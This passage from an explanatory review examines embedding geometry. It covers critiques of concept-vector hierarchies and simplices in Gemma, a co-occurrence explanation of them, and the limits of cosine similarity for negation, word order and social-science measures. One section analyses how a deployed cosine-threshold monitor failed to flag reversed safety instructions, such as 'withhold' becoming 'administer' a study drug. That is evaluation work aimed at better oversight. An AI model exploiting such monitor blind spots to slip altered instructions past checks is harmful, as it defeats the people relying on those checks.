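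The test's results follow directly from the vectors, even though it resembles an intervention on the model. In any context, the change in the log-odds between two words is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between their vectors. The table therefore expresses the geometry as probabilities, and it can't show whether Gemma's earlier layers produce or use a direction for "animal".

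### The same pictures from nonsense

In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, critics ran the original code on different words. They had ChatGPT list words for six emotions, including joy and sadness, and fill five nonsense categories with about a hundred unrelated words each. One nonsense category began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

The plots looked much like those for animals. Joy appeared perpendicular to sadness, though the critics had expected opposites to point in opposite directions. The nonsense categories had the same right angles and formed a simplex. An extended version of the critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, adds a test that replaced Gemma's trained unembedding vectors with random numbers. The animal categories still produced the same shapes.

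One reason is that random vectors in high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random unit vectors is a sum of n products, where n is the number of dimensions. Each product averages zero and has a variance of 1/n², so the cosine has a variance of 1/n and a standard deviation of 1/√n. In three dimensions the standard deviation is 0.58, and angles far from 90 degrees are common. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions it is 0.022, so nearly all random pairs are within four degrees of a right angle.

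This also makes nonsense categories look well separated. When a hundred random vectors of length one are averaged, the dot product of each vector with the average is 1/100 from its own contribution, plus small chance contributions from the other 99. Dividing by the squared length of the average gives roughly 1 ± 0.22. For a word outside the list, the result is 0 ± 0.22. Any list of a hundred words would therefore separate cleanly from the rest of the vocabulary in a plot that shows the words used to fit the vector. Held-out words are a better test because they did not contribute to the average.

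### A hierarchy of six letters

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives an example in which the right angles are exact. Suppose a model's vocabulary is the letters a to f, each with a vector of six numbers. Whitening without subtracting the mean puts the six vectors at right angles to each other, as it did with the items in Steck and colleagues' proof. We can then write a as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), b as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on.

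Now declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". The vector for "blegg" is the average of its members:

- blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0)
- lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- lant − blegg = (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product of the first and last lines is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, which is the right angle that the theory predicts for a hierarchy. (The critique adds up the members instead of averaging them, which gives −2. The average has the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires, so the critics' conclusion still holds.)

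The right angle depends only on one list being nested inside the other, so it appears even when the categories are meaningless and the original vectors are arbitrary. The average of m perpendicular vectors of length one has a dot product of 1/m with each of them and with itself. The average of any smaller list drawn from the same vectors therefore also has a dot product of 1/m with the full average. The difference between the two averages then has a dot product of zero with the full average, so it is perpendicular to it.

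Whitening reduces the typical overlap between Gemma's token vectors to the level of random vectors, though it can't make them all perpendicular because Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions. Whatever the vectors were like before, the root-mean-square dot product between two of them after whitening is about 1/√2,048, or 0.022, of their average squared length.

This property also makes whitening useful for repairing the similarity scores of crowded vectors, since the pairs that are still similar stand out. Because whitening produces cosines near zero by default, a high cosine afterward is informative but one near zero is not. Park and colleagues' theory predicts some high cosines, since sibling categories such as "bird" and "mammal" should share the "animal" part, but its best-known prediction is a right angle, which means a cosine of zero.

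The critics raise a related objection to how angles are measured. The definition of the measure requires concepts that vary independently to be perpendicular, but a measure that made every concept perpendicular to every other would also satisfy it.

### Why a few points form a simplex

Three points form a triangle unless they lie exactly on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. The general version of these shapes is called a simplex, and in 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 points form one unless they line up in a similarly exact way. The vectors for five categories will therefore almost certainly form a simplex, whether the categories are kinds of animal or lists of unrelated things such as toasters and penguins. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* similarly argues that it would take an astronomical number of random categories before one fell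 inside the shape formed by the others.

The size of the simplex is more informative than its existence. A reader of the first critique suspected that ChatGPT's lists weren't random enough, and one of the critics agreed that most of the words named objects or living things. The reader instead drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary and still found simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than the corners for the animal categories.

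If the average cosine between pairs of m unit vectors is c, the squared length of their average is (1 + (m − 1)c)/m. For a hundred unrelated words, c is zero and the average has length 0.1, but if c is 0.1, the length is 0.33. A corner's distance from the centre therefore reflects how much the words in a category have in common, even though the shape itself does not depend on the words.

### The reply and the new controls

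The paper's first author, Park, replied that the critics had plotted joy in a plane defined by sadness and emotions in general, without estimating a vector for joy. When Park estimated vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' lists, the cosine between them was 0.22. The cosine between sadness and the difference "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, so those two were not at a right angle, contrary to the critics' caption.

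The correction is fair, but 0.68 is weak evidence against the main objection, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give 0.71 on the same measure. The cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness is more informative. It is ten times the standard deviation for random vectors, and it fits the theory, in which joy and sadness share a component for "emotion". The critics report that Park and colleagues also argued by email that the two need not be opposed, since some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. This didn't settle the critics' worry about using such vectors to steer a model, because moving away from sadness would still mean moving slightly away from joy.

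Park accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines. The revised paper compares the real hierarchy with three controls by measuring the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors.

The first control replaces the real parent with a random category, which moves the cosine far from zero. Park and colleagues correctly conclude that the right angles are not just a product of high dimensions, but almost any vectors would pass this control. If a child's vector is unrelated to the supposed parent's and has the same length, subtracting the parent's vector from the child's gives a vector whose cosine with the parent's is −0.71.

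The second control keeps the real parents but shuffles the words' vectors. The right angles remain, as in the six-letter example, because the words assigned to "bird" are still among those assigned to "animal". By itself, this result supports much of the critique.

In the third control, the researchers estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so the sample for "bird" included words missing from the sample for "animal". The cosine stayed near zero with Gemma's real vectors but moved to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors, nine standard deviations from what two random vectors would give.

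The averages from the six-letter example explain this number. If the vectors have nothing to do with meaning, a parent's vector has a dot product of ‖v‖² with the words in its sample and about zero with all others. About 30% of the child's words are missing from the parent's sample, so the child's average has a dot product of only about 0.7‖v‖² with the parent's vector. Subtracting ‖v‖² gives a negative number. For a parent with two to three times as many words as the child, the cosine is between −0.24 and −0.19. In Gemma's real vectors, the missing bird words have nearly the same dot product with the "animal" vector as the included ones, so the right angle remains.

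The third control therefore tests whether the "animal" vector also works for animals outside its sample, which the held-out words had tested more directly. Shuffled vectors fail both tests, which contradicts the critics' claim that the findings are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". A comparison of siblings also contradicts this claim, because their vectors are similar in the real data and nearly perpendicular after shuffling.

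The controls are evidence that Gemma's word vectors group words by category, but the right angle follows from this grouping and the way the theory sets the vectors' lengths, so it isn't a separate discovery. The controls support the simplex pictures even less. In the reply, Park describes the contribution of that part of the work as a definition of vectors with meaningful lengths. Park also says that words should cluster at the corners, but in practice they are somewhat scattered.

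### Broad branches first

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) argues that word vectors group words by category because words that are close in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. The paper measures this tendency in English Wikipedia using M*, the co-occurrence table behind word2vec. By the paper's fitted curve, the average entry is about 0.57 for words one link apart in WordNet, 0.17 for two links and 0.05 for three.

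The rest of the argument resembles the explanation of the ring of months, with a tree in place of the calendar. Suppose "organism" divides into "animal" and "plant", "animal" into "bird" and "fish", and "plant" into "flower" and "tree". For simplicity, let a word's entry with itself be 1, and the entry for two words halve with each link between them. "Bird" and "fish" are two links apart, so their entry is 1/4. "Bird" and "flower" are four links apart, so their entry is 1/16.

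Give "animal", "bird" and "fish" a score of +1, "plant", "flower" and "tree" a score of −1, and "organism" a score of 0. Multiplying by the table, as in the example of the months, changes the score of "bird" to

1 + ½ + ¼ − ⅛ − 1/16 − 1/16 = 1.5.

The other animal words also get 1.5, the plant words get −1.5, and "organism" stays at 0. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.5. If we instead give "bird" +1, "fish" −1 and everything else 0, "bird" gets 1 − ¼ = 0.75, "fish" gets −0.75, and the contributions cancel for all the other words. The four largest patterns are:

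| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words have the same sign | 2.64 |
| Animals against plants | 1.5 |
| Bird against fish | 0.75 |
| Flower against tree | 0.75 |

The contrast between animals and plants has a larger eigenvalue than the contrast between birds and fish because it involves more words, and words on the same side reinforce one another. The main directions of an embedding therefore separate the broad branches before the finer ones. Nava and Wyart proved that the main contrasts come in this order for any perfectly regular tree if co-occurrence is above chance and always falls with distance. WordNet is irregular and real counts are noisy, so the order in real vectors can only be approximate.

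### Testing the order

Nava and Wyart looked for this order in small trees drawn from WordNet. They kept 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma and have one clear sense. From these they sampled 15-word trees, with two branches at each split and three levels below the top word. Only 21 top words had enough descendants, but most of these allowed many different trees, and they sampled up to 5,000 for each top word.

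For each tree, they compared the k largest patterns predicted by their fitted curve with the k largest patterns in the words' actual vectors. The score is

(1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²,

where the columns of U and V are the two sets of patterns and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if both sets span the same space. For random directions in a tree of 15 words, it averages k/15, or 0.13 for two patterns and 0.27 for four.

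That standard is too easy to meet, because the largest predicted pattern gives every word the same sign. Any group of words with something in common will roughly match it, whatever the order of the branches. Nava and Wyart therefore also used a stricter permutation null. They kept the same 15 vectors but shuffled their positions in the tree, so that the vector for "fish" might take the position of "plant".

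Both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors scored above this null, and well above a second null that used vectors from random words. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 top words qualified, and most of them still scored above the shuffled positions. The results also held for a different decay curve. Nava and Wyart plot the scores as curves without a table, so the agreement is easier to compare with chance than to summarize in a single number.

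The word2vec-style vectors come from the same Wikipedia counts as the fitted curve, so some agreement was likely. Gemma is the more independent test because its vectors were not used to fit the curve.

This prediction could have failed in ways that the earlier pictures could not. People often mention birds with trees and fish with water plants, so the largest contrast in the vectors might have been between land and water instead of between animals and plants, and the method would have shown this. Random vectors would also have failed, because perpendicular vectors of equal length have no largest pattern and so no order. Whitening works against the predicted order for the same reason, but Gemma's vectors showed that order with and without it.

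### Function or statistics

Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test of right angles on vectors computed from the WordNet tree and the fitted curve alone, using the same estimation method and the same separate 70% samples. The cosines were again close to zero, although not exactly zero even without noise, and they moved away from zero when the vectors were shuffled. The pattern can therefore arise without a language model.

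They conclude that the geometry may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". The second claim is harder to accept than the first, because their experiment shows that falling co-occurrence is enough to produce similar geometry, not what produced Gemma's. Gemma learned by predicting the next token, and their theorem covers only word2vec-type vectors. Park and colleagues set out to describe how a model's concept vectors must be arranged if they exist, not why training creates them. Both accounts could be right, one about what the vectors allow the model to do and the other about where they come from.

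Nearly all the evidence for both accounts comes from the vectors of the last step. Park and colleagues' whitening applies only there, and they leave the geometry of the inner layers as an open question. Nava and Wyart looked at the middle layer of Gemma 2B and of Llama 3.2 1B, and found the predicted order was much weaker, though still better than chance. They did not try other layers, and they gave each model a single capitalized word, such as "Animal", with no sentence around it, so the weak result may be due to the prompt as much as to the model.

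## Sentence embeddings and reversals of meaning

Sentence encoders tend to give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning, but it doesn't follow that sentences with similar vectors mean the same thing. Many programs that compare texts still assume that two sentences with a high cosine similarity have the same meaning. For example, a chatbot may reuse a stored answer if a new question's embedding is close enough to an old one's.

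Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, questioned whether the closeness of two vectors shows that they hold the same information. They took three vectors for each sentence from BERT and three related models: the average over the sentence's tokens, the vector of a special marker for the whole sentence, and the vector of a random token. In Electra, the first two were nearly at right angles but did about equally well on 216 language tasks. In RoBERTa, all three were close together, but their performance differed widely. Each comparison used vectors from the same sentence, so the experiment doesn't show whether different sentences with similar vectors agree in meaning.

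### Adding up the parts

The simplest model of a sentence vector is the sum of its words' vectors. Suppose the word vectors all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another. Adding "not" to a sentence of n words then gives a vector whose cosine with the original is √(n/(n + 1)), which is 0.95 for ten words and 0.98 for thirty. A paraphrase that replaces every word with a synonym, each at a cosine of 0.6 from the word it replaces, has a cosine of 0.6 with the original. In this model a negation is much closer to the original than a paraphrase is, even though "not" has a vector of its own. Word order has no effect, so "the nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse" have a cosine of 1.

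Real encoders are more complicated, but addition approximates them well for short phrases. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the vectors of 8,956 compound words, such as "toothache", from the vectors of their two parts. They compared addition with ridge regression, which learns how to weight and mix the parts. They also measured how much the distribution of cosines for addition differed from that for random pairs of compounds, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap).

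| Embedding model | Cosine with the true vector, addition | Cosine with the true vector, regression | Separation of addition from random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.824 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.829 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.819 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.289 |

Compared with random pairs, BERT's vectors match the sums of their parts far less well than those of the other three models, which are nearly tied. BERT has the highest raw cosine and OpenAI the lowest, but BERT's vectors are so close together that random compounds score nearly as high.

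That baseline doesn't rule out an effect of shared wording. "Tooth" and "ache" both appear in "toothache", while a random pair such as "bookstore" and "seashell" usually has no word in common. Addition worked as well for invented compounds such as "zoodough". Nagar and colleagues take this as a sign that the additive pattern comes from the models' architecture rather than their training, but it shows only that a compound needn't have appeared in the training data. To separate the effects of architecture and training, they would have had to test an untrained model.

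In *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings*, Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) asked whether sentences combine like sets. If one sentence says that Emma enjoyed a walk in the park and took photographs, and another that she walked in the park and admired the flowers, their overlap is "Emma walked in the park". Their union includes both the photographs and the flowers, and their difference is what appears only in the first. The researchers had GPT-3.5 merge neighbouring sentences from news articles to make about 192,000 examples, and tested 16 encoders on them. Small encoders built for sentences, especially the SBERT family, met the criteria for these set operations more often than vectors taken from large language models.

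However, several of the criteria are too easy to meet. Under one criterion, the overlap's vector should lie between the two original vectors when projected onto their plane. With OpenAI's GPT-3 embeddings, it did in 99.79% of cases. But the union's vector usually did too, so the test can't distinguish the content two sentences share from their combined content. Any sentence equally similar to both will also be projected midway between them, even if it is about something else.

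Another criterion requires the vector A − B, where A and B are the vectors of the two sentences, to be more similar to the difference sentence than to B. If A and B have length one, the dot product of A − B with B is cos(A, B) − 1, which is never positive, so an unrelated sentence, with a dot product near zero, would usually pass too. SBERT's smaller version met this criterion 76% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen 49%, but these figures are averages over several required margins. A fixed margin is harder to reach when all of a model's cosines are close together, as they often are in large language models. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not examined how well their criteria distinguish between models.

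### Negated sentences

The sum model's prediction about negation is roughly right for many encoders. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) uses the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", which people rated as almost equivalent to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine encoders gave the DNA sentence a higher cosine with its negation than with the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. In one version of the GTE encoder, the cosines were 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase.

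Over a larger collection of sentence pairs, the result depended on how similar people had judged the two sentences to be. When they were nearly equivalent, eight recent encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time on average. The negation was closer in 52% of cases when the sentences were only roughly equivalent, and in 99% when they had little in common. This last result is hardly a mistake, since a sentence and its negation are at least about the same thing, and someone searching for whether a drug causes drowsiness will want to find a page that says it does not.

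A single word affects the embedding of a longer sentence even less. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from an encoder called SONAR, in which adding "very well" to a long sentence about research funding produced a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the two sentences raised the cosine to 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) reports that negations and other small edits had less effect in questionnaires and full-length web sentences than in short sentences, as the sum model predicts.

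But a small effect on the cosine doesn't mean that the vector lacks the information. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) identifies 13 coordinates of BERT's vectors that respond strongly to negation. Cao made use of such coordinates. Since a cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, he could calculate how much coordinate k added to the cosine with a paraphrase, minus how much it added to the cosine with a negation. Averaging this difference over training examples gives v_k, and the new weight of the coordinate is proportional to

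e^(a·v_k),

where a controls how strongly the weights favour coordinates that help.

Cao tested the weights on questions that offer three possible paraphrases. The options mix negations with opposites, so they have to be read carefully. With ordinary cosine, the eight encoders got 59% right, compared with 33% for guessing. With weights learned from 200 examples, they got 74% right on the rest. The encoders' vectors therefore already contained information about negation that ordinary cosine underweighted.

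*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in CLIP, which matches images with text. The study compared the images that CLIP ranks highest for "a dog" and "no dog", and did the same for many other objects. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.94. When the query was "no X", an image without the object outscored one with it only 11% of the time. Yet changing "X" to "not X" moved the text vectors in similar directions for different objects (average cosine 0.62), and ranking images by this direction alone put the right one first 70% of the time. The score contained a correct signal for "not", but the much larger signal for the object outweighed it.

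### Wording and meaning in the same test

The negation and the paraphrase that Cao compares differ in wording as well as in meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, argues that this follows from how people write. Writers usually reverse an instruction by inserting or swapping a word, whereas restating it faithfully in fresh words means replacing most of them. In Frias's examples, word overlap with the original (the words in both texts as a share of all the words in either) was about 72% for reversals and about 6% for full restatements. A test that compares natural reversals with natural restatements therefore can't show whether the cosine responds to meaning or to word overlap.

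A 2 × 2 design fixes this problem by varying wording and meaning separately. Each original instruction, or anchor, gets four variants. In this invented example, the anchor is "Delete the log files every night", and the numbers are possible cosine similarities between its embedding and each variant's.

| | Wording close to the anchor | Wording far from the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| **Same instruction** | "Delete the log files each night" (0.95) | "Once a day, wipe the saved records" (0.65) |
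| **Opposite instruction** | "Keep the log files every night" (0.90) | "Never wipe the saved records" (0.60) |

The naive test compares the opposite instruction in the bottom left cell, which scores 0.90, with the faithful one in the top right, which scores 0.65. If every anchor behaved like this, the AUROC, or the chance that a faithful variant outscores an opposite one, would be 0. The balanced test compares variants within each column, where the faithful one always scores 0.05 higher, so the same cosines give an AUROC of 1.

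Frias wrote ten anchors for each of two tasks, which gave 80 pairs in all. The tasks were to decide whether two hypotheses differ and whether a rewritten instruction keeps a constraint. Frias matched the lexical overlap in a separate step that used no encoder, so that no model's cosines could influence the choice of sentences. Frias then tested nine configurations of seven encoders on both tasks, which gave 18 combinations.

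| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Close opposites against distant restatements (naive) | 0.000 in 13 of 18 combinations, at most 0.040 in the rest |
| Same against opposite meaning, with overlap held constant | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Close against distant wording, with meaning held constant | 0.975 to 1.000 |

All the encoders detected the difference in wording almost perfectly, but how well they detected differences in meaning varied from not at all to fairly well. When Frias compared only reversals and paraphrases that shared about 72% of their words with the anchor, the two best encoders, bge and mxbai, scored between 0.79 and 0.90.

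Frias, the study's only author, acknowledges that it is small. One annotator labelled all the pairs, ten per cell, and a single language model generated the texts, which are mostly short instructions about software or medicine. bge's best score, 0.900, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.00, and most of the intervals for individual groups include chance, so the study can't reliably rank the encoders. Its main finding, about test design, needs less data, because a large enough effect of wording will reverse the naive comparison whatever the effect of meaning.

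### Two opposite errors

The first error is to treat similar wording as agreement. Frias examined a deployed monitoring tool that was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original. It raised one only if the cosine between the two instructions' embeddings fell below 0.60. When "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" became "Administer the study drug…", the cosine was 0.9608, so the tool raised no alarm. It missed all 56 altered instructions in the test, whose cosines were all above 0.83.

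The tool also flagged none of the 15 faithful rewrites, so the threshold was part of the problem. But a better threshold would have helped little, because none raised balanced accuracy above 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of altered instructions caught and the share of faithful ones let through, and guessing gives 0.5.

Popular software libraries use cosine thresholds in similar ways. By default, one tool in LlamaIndex counts an answer as correct if its cosine with a reference answer is at least 0.8, and a filter in LangChain treats documents as redundant above 0.95. Across all of Frias's encoders and tasks and five thresholds in use, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700, with a median of 0.525. Even for the good encoders, the best thresholds for closely worded and distantly worded pairs typically differed by 0.26.

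One fix is to give the tool the lexical overlap as well as the cosine, so that it can correct for wording. Frias fitted such a rule to the sentences from the 2 × 2 design and tested it on two other sets of instructions. Its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on the first set but only 0.533 on the second, which was written in a separate session. Overlap and meaning were related differently in the second set.

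The second error is to conclude from a naive test that embeddings can't represent negation. Even an AUROC of 0.000 doesn't establish this, because an encoder with some sensitivity to negation would produce the same result if wording had a larger effect. Frias made a version of this error when he briefly treated as a main result his finding that reversals moved the vectors less than restatements did in all 180 comparisons. With overlap matched, reversals moved the vectors more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

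The same objection applies to Cao's figures. His encoders scored much higher than an AUROC of zero, though, probably because his paraphrases stayed closer to the original wording. For instance, the two sentences about polar bears share "polar bear", "may", "fight" and "obesity".

The monitoring tool did even worse on changes from "must" to "should" than on negations. Its AUROC for these changes was 0.000 in one set of texts and 0.125 in another, compared with 0.433 and 0.442 for negations. These texts were not matched for overlap, so the figures also reflect wording, but they show that a weakened obligation can be harder to detect than a reversed one.

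Training encoders to handle negation may not help with such cases. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes a method that pulls the embedding of "I will probably go to school" towards that of "I will go to school" and pushes that of "I will not go to school" away. This is sensible for most purposes, but it could make checks of safety instructions worse, because those checks have to catch the difference between a firm statement and a hedged one.

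### When only the order changes

*Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026), a larger study with matched overlap, reported less favourable results. It used PAWS-X, a collection of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words. Some pairs are paraphrases, and others differ in meaning because words have changed places, as in "the train from Paris to Rome" and "the train from Rome to Paris". On 900 English pairs, cosine similarity separated paraphrases from non-paraphrases with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.65 for most encoders and 0.70 for the best.

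Language models did far better when given both sentences together. Deng put the two sentences in one input and trained a linear probe on the model's internal vector at the end. The probe's AUROC was about 0.90 to 0.96 for models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It fell to chance when a random sentence replaced the second one, so the probe was responding to the relation between the two.

Deng concludes that a model computes sameness of meaning from a pair of sentences, and that it is not a property of their separate vectors. Part of the evidence is that a linear probe trained on the two separate vectors, joined end to end, scored near chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear probe can only add a score for the first sentence to a score for the second. Suppose each vector had a coordinate equal to +1 for travel from Paris to Rome and −1 for the reverse. The sentences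 agree when the two coordinates are equal, but no weighted sum can separate (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) from (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), so the probe would fail even though both vectors clearly encode the direction of travel.

Other tests avoid this problem. A probe that used the products and differences of the coordinates, and so could detect such a match, still reached only 0.51 to 0.62 on most models. With 49,000 training pairs, a small neural network reached 0.72 to 0.75. The separate vectors therefore contain some of the information, but it is hard to extract. Deng says the claim is about how accessible the information is, not whether it exists.

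Training can make differences in word order detectable from cosine similarity. Three encoders that Deng trained further on PAWS-X scored 0.87 to 0.93 on that dataset using cosine alone, but their correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity fell from almost 0.9 to about 0.6. A single cosine has to reflect every kind of similarity, and making it respond strongly to word order made it a poorer measure of the others.

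Deng's and Frias's results are compatible if encoders detect a changed word better than a changed word order. "Withhold" and "administer" have different vectors, whereas swapping Paris and Rome leaves the set of words the same. The type of pair also matters within Deng's results. On questions from the website Quora, also matched for overlap, three untuned encoders scored between 0.81 and 0.83, probably because many of those questions differ in topic. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even encoders trained for semantic similarity handle changes in attributes and relations poorly when most of the words stay the same, and recommends that researchers routinely test for this.

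### Concept and nuisance

Lexical overlap is one of many things that can affect a similarity score. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is about social scientists' use of embeddings to measure abstract qualities such as novelty, creativity or bias. For example, a researcher might score a scientific paper's novelty by the distance between its embedding and those of earlier papers. The "proxy presumption" is assuming that this distance measures novelty without checking.

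To show what can go wrong, Li and colleagues imagine an ideal encoder that keeps the concept of interest, c, in one part of the vector and everything else, z, in another. They call z the nuisance, and it includes topic, style and length. The cosine between texts i and j is then

cos = (c_i·c_j + z_i·z_j) / ( √(‖c_i‖² + ‖z_i‖²) · √(‖c_j‖² + ‖z_j‖²) ).

Suppose the concept part c has length 1 in both texts and is either the same or exactly opposite, while the nuisance part z is either the same or at a right angle. The table gives the cosines when z has length 1 and when it has length 5.

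| Concept | Nuisance | Cosine, ‖z‖ = 1 | Cosine, ‖z‖ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 |
| opposite | same | 0 | 24/26 = 0.92 |
| same | unrelated | 0.5 | 1/26 = 0.04 |
| opposite | unrelated | −0.5 | −1/26 = −0.04 |

With the longer nuisance part, two texts on the same topic that take opposite positions have a cosine of 0.92, and two texts on different topics that agree have a cosine of 0.04. The pattern is the same as in the 2 × 2 design, with topic in place of wording. Judged by cosine, a routine paper on an unusual subject would look more novel than an original paper on a familiar one.

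Real embeddings show such effects. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used an algorithm to group tweets and bills about US politics by their embeddings, and the groups partly reflected the texts' sources. After the researchers removed the directions that predicted the source, the groups mixed the sources more evenly and still matched subjects such as immigration. This fix requires labels for the unwanted feature, which are easy to get for a text's source but harder to get for its style.

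### Whether unlabelled text can separate the two

Li and colleagues also argue that training on unlabelled text can't be relied on to separate c from z. Let h be the list of all the factors behind a text, c and z together, and let G be the process that turns h into the text. If the factors are independent and each follows the same bell curve centred on zero, a plot of many such lists is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle.

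Now rotate the cloud with a matrix R. The rotated factors Rh have exactly the same distribution as h. If we also define a new process G′(x) = G(Rᵀx), which undoes the rotation before producing the text, then

G′(Rh) = G(RᵀRh) = G(h),

so the two accounts produce the same texts equally often. No amount of text can show which is right. With one concept, one nuisance and a rotation of 45°, the first coordinate in the second account is (c − z)/√2, an equal mixture of the two.

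The proof depends on the cloud being round, but its conclusion also holds for distributions other than bell curves, provided that nothing else restricts the model. If c and z were instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, their points would fill a square, and rotating it by 45° would give a diamond. A model that could only rotate its axes could then find the right ones from the shape of the data. The shape wouldn't identify the axes for a model that could also bend them, because it could bend the square into a round cloud, rotate the cloud, and bend it back into a square.

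The rotation argument also has less bearing on cosine similarity than the paper implies. Rotation doesn't change any cosine, so the values in the table would be the same in both accounts. Cosine mixes concept and nuisance because it adds up all the coordinates, and it would do so even if training had found the right axes, as Li and colleagues' example of an ideal encoder shows. Rotation doesn't destroy information either. The concept is still a weighted sum of the new coordinates, so a probe trained on labelled examples could recover it. The argument does rule out a guarantee that some coordinate or direction found without labels is the concept.

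Many sentence encoders also learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as paraphrases, which give them information that the theorem doesn't account for. Training on such pairs can favour meaning over style, but it doesn't necessarily separate novelty from topic. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) reports that methods without labels for the nuisance can remove much of its influence, sometimes almost as well as methods with labels. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only a guarantee of success. The paper adds that no single measure is enough to establish that a method has succeeded.

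### Checks for a measure of novelty

Li and colleagues propose a procedure for justifying such measures, adapted from psychological testing. Researchers first define the concept, list the likely nuisances, and collect texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline. They then design the score so that it depends less on the nuisances. One suggestion is to have a language model rewrite each text without the concept but with the same topic, and to subtract the rewritten version's score:

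Ĉ = f(original) − f(rewritten).

For novelty, the rewriting would remove a paper's claims to be new. The score might then measure how strongly those claims were worded. A paper with a new idea but few such claims would lose little in the rewriting and so score low.

The last stage is a set of five checks. Applied to novelty, they would look like this:

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Stability | Do papers keep nearly the same scores with a similar encoder or a slightly different procedure? |
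| Agreement | Do the scores match experts' ratings of novelty? |
| Separation from nuisances | How well do topic, style, length and year predict the score, and does the score improve on them in predicting experts' labels? |
| Known groups | Does the score separate papers widely regarded as original from routine ones? |
| Outcomes | Does the score predict something that novelty should affect, and fail to predict something it shouldn't? |

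The same checks would suit a measure of creativity, since an unusual subject or an ornate style could inflate the score. Li and colleagues consider the third check the most informative, because a score can be stable and agree with experts while mostly tracking topic. They looked for such evidence in 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that measure social concepts in text. None fully showed that its measure was distinct from nuisances, 11 did so partly, and only one showed that its measure predicted a real-world outcome. But many of these papers present hand-labelled collections or trained classifiers, so they provide little evidence of how often researchers simply give a raw cosine the name of a concept. Li and colleagues also note that independent raters have not yet repeated the coding.

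Li and colleagues tried two of the checks on a score for gratitude in Reddit comments. Eight versions of the score agreed well, with a reliability of 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the check on nuisances, length and style explained 2% of the variation in the score, while a set of "topic" variables explained 78%. They take this to mean that nuisances largely account for the score.

A simpler explanation is that the topic variables, which were meant to capture a nuisance, also captured the normal way of expressing gratitude. They were built from the words in each comment, and the comments that scored highest were "Thanks!!", "Thank you!" and "Thanks". The topic variables alone predicted the human labels with an AUROC of 0.966, and adding the score raised this to 0.983. Regression can't separate a concept from its vocabulary when the two nearly always occur together. A matched design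 could, by comparing sincere thanks with sarcastic thanks. The score wrongly counted as gratitude one sarcastic comment that began "Yeah thank you" and went on to call the reader ungrateful.

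## Philosophical terms, moral judgements and changes of meaning

In ordinary English an abduction is a kidnapping, but in philosophy it is a kind of inference. WordSim-353 and similar lists of rated word pairs record the ordinary senses of words, so they can't show whether an embedding has captured a specialist sense. An embedding that had learned the specialist sense well might even score lower. Van Boven and Bloem (2021) point out in *Eliciting explicit knowledge from domain experts in direct intrinsic evaluation* that a philosopher's vocabulary has at most one native speaker, and that everyone else knows it only from study. General readers therefore can't supply better ratings.

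Tests of moral judgement and of historical changes in meaning have a similar problem, because they too need a standard from outside the vectors.

### An expert map of Quine's vocabulary

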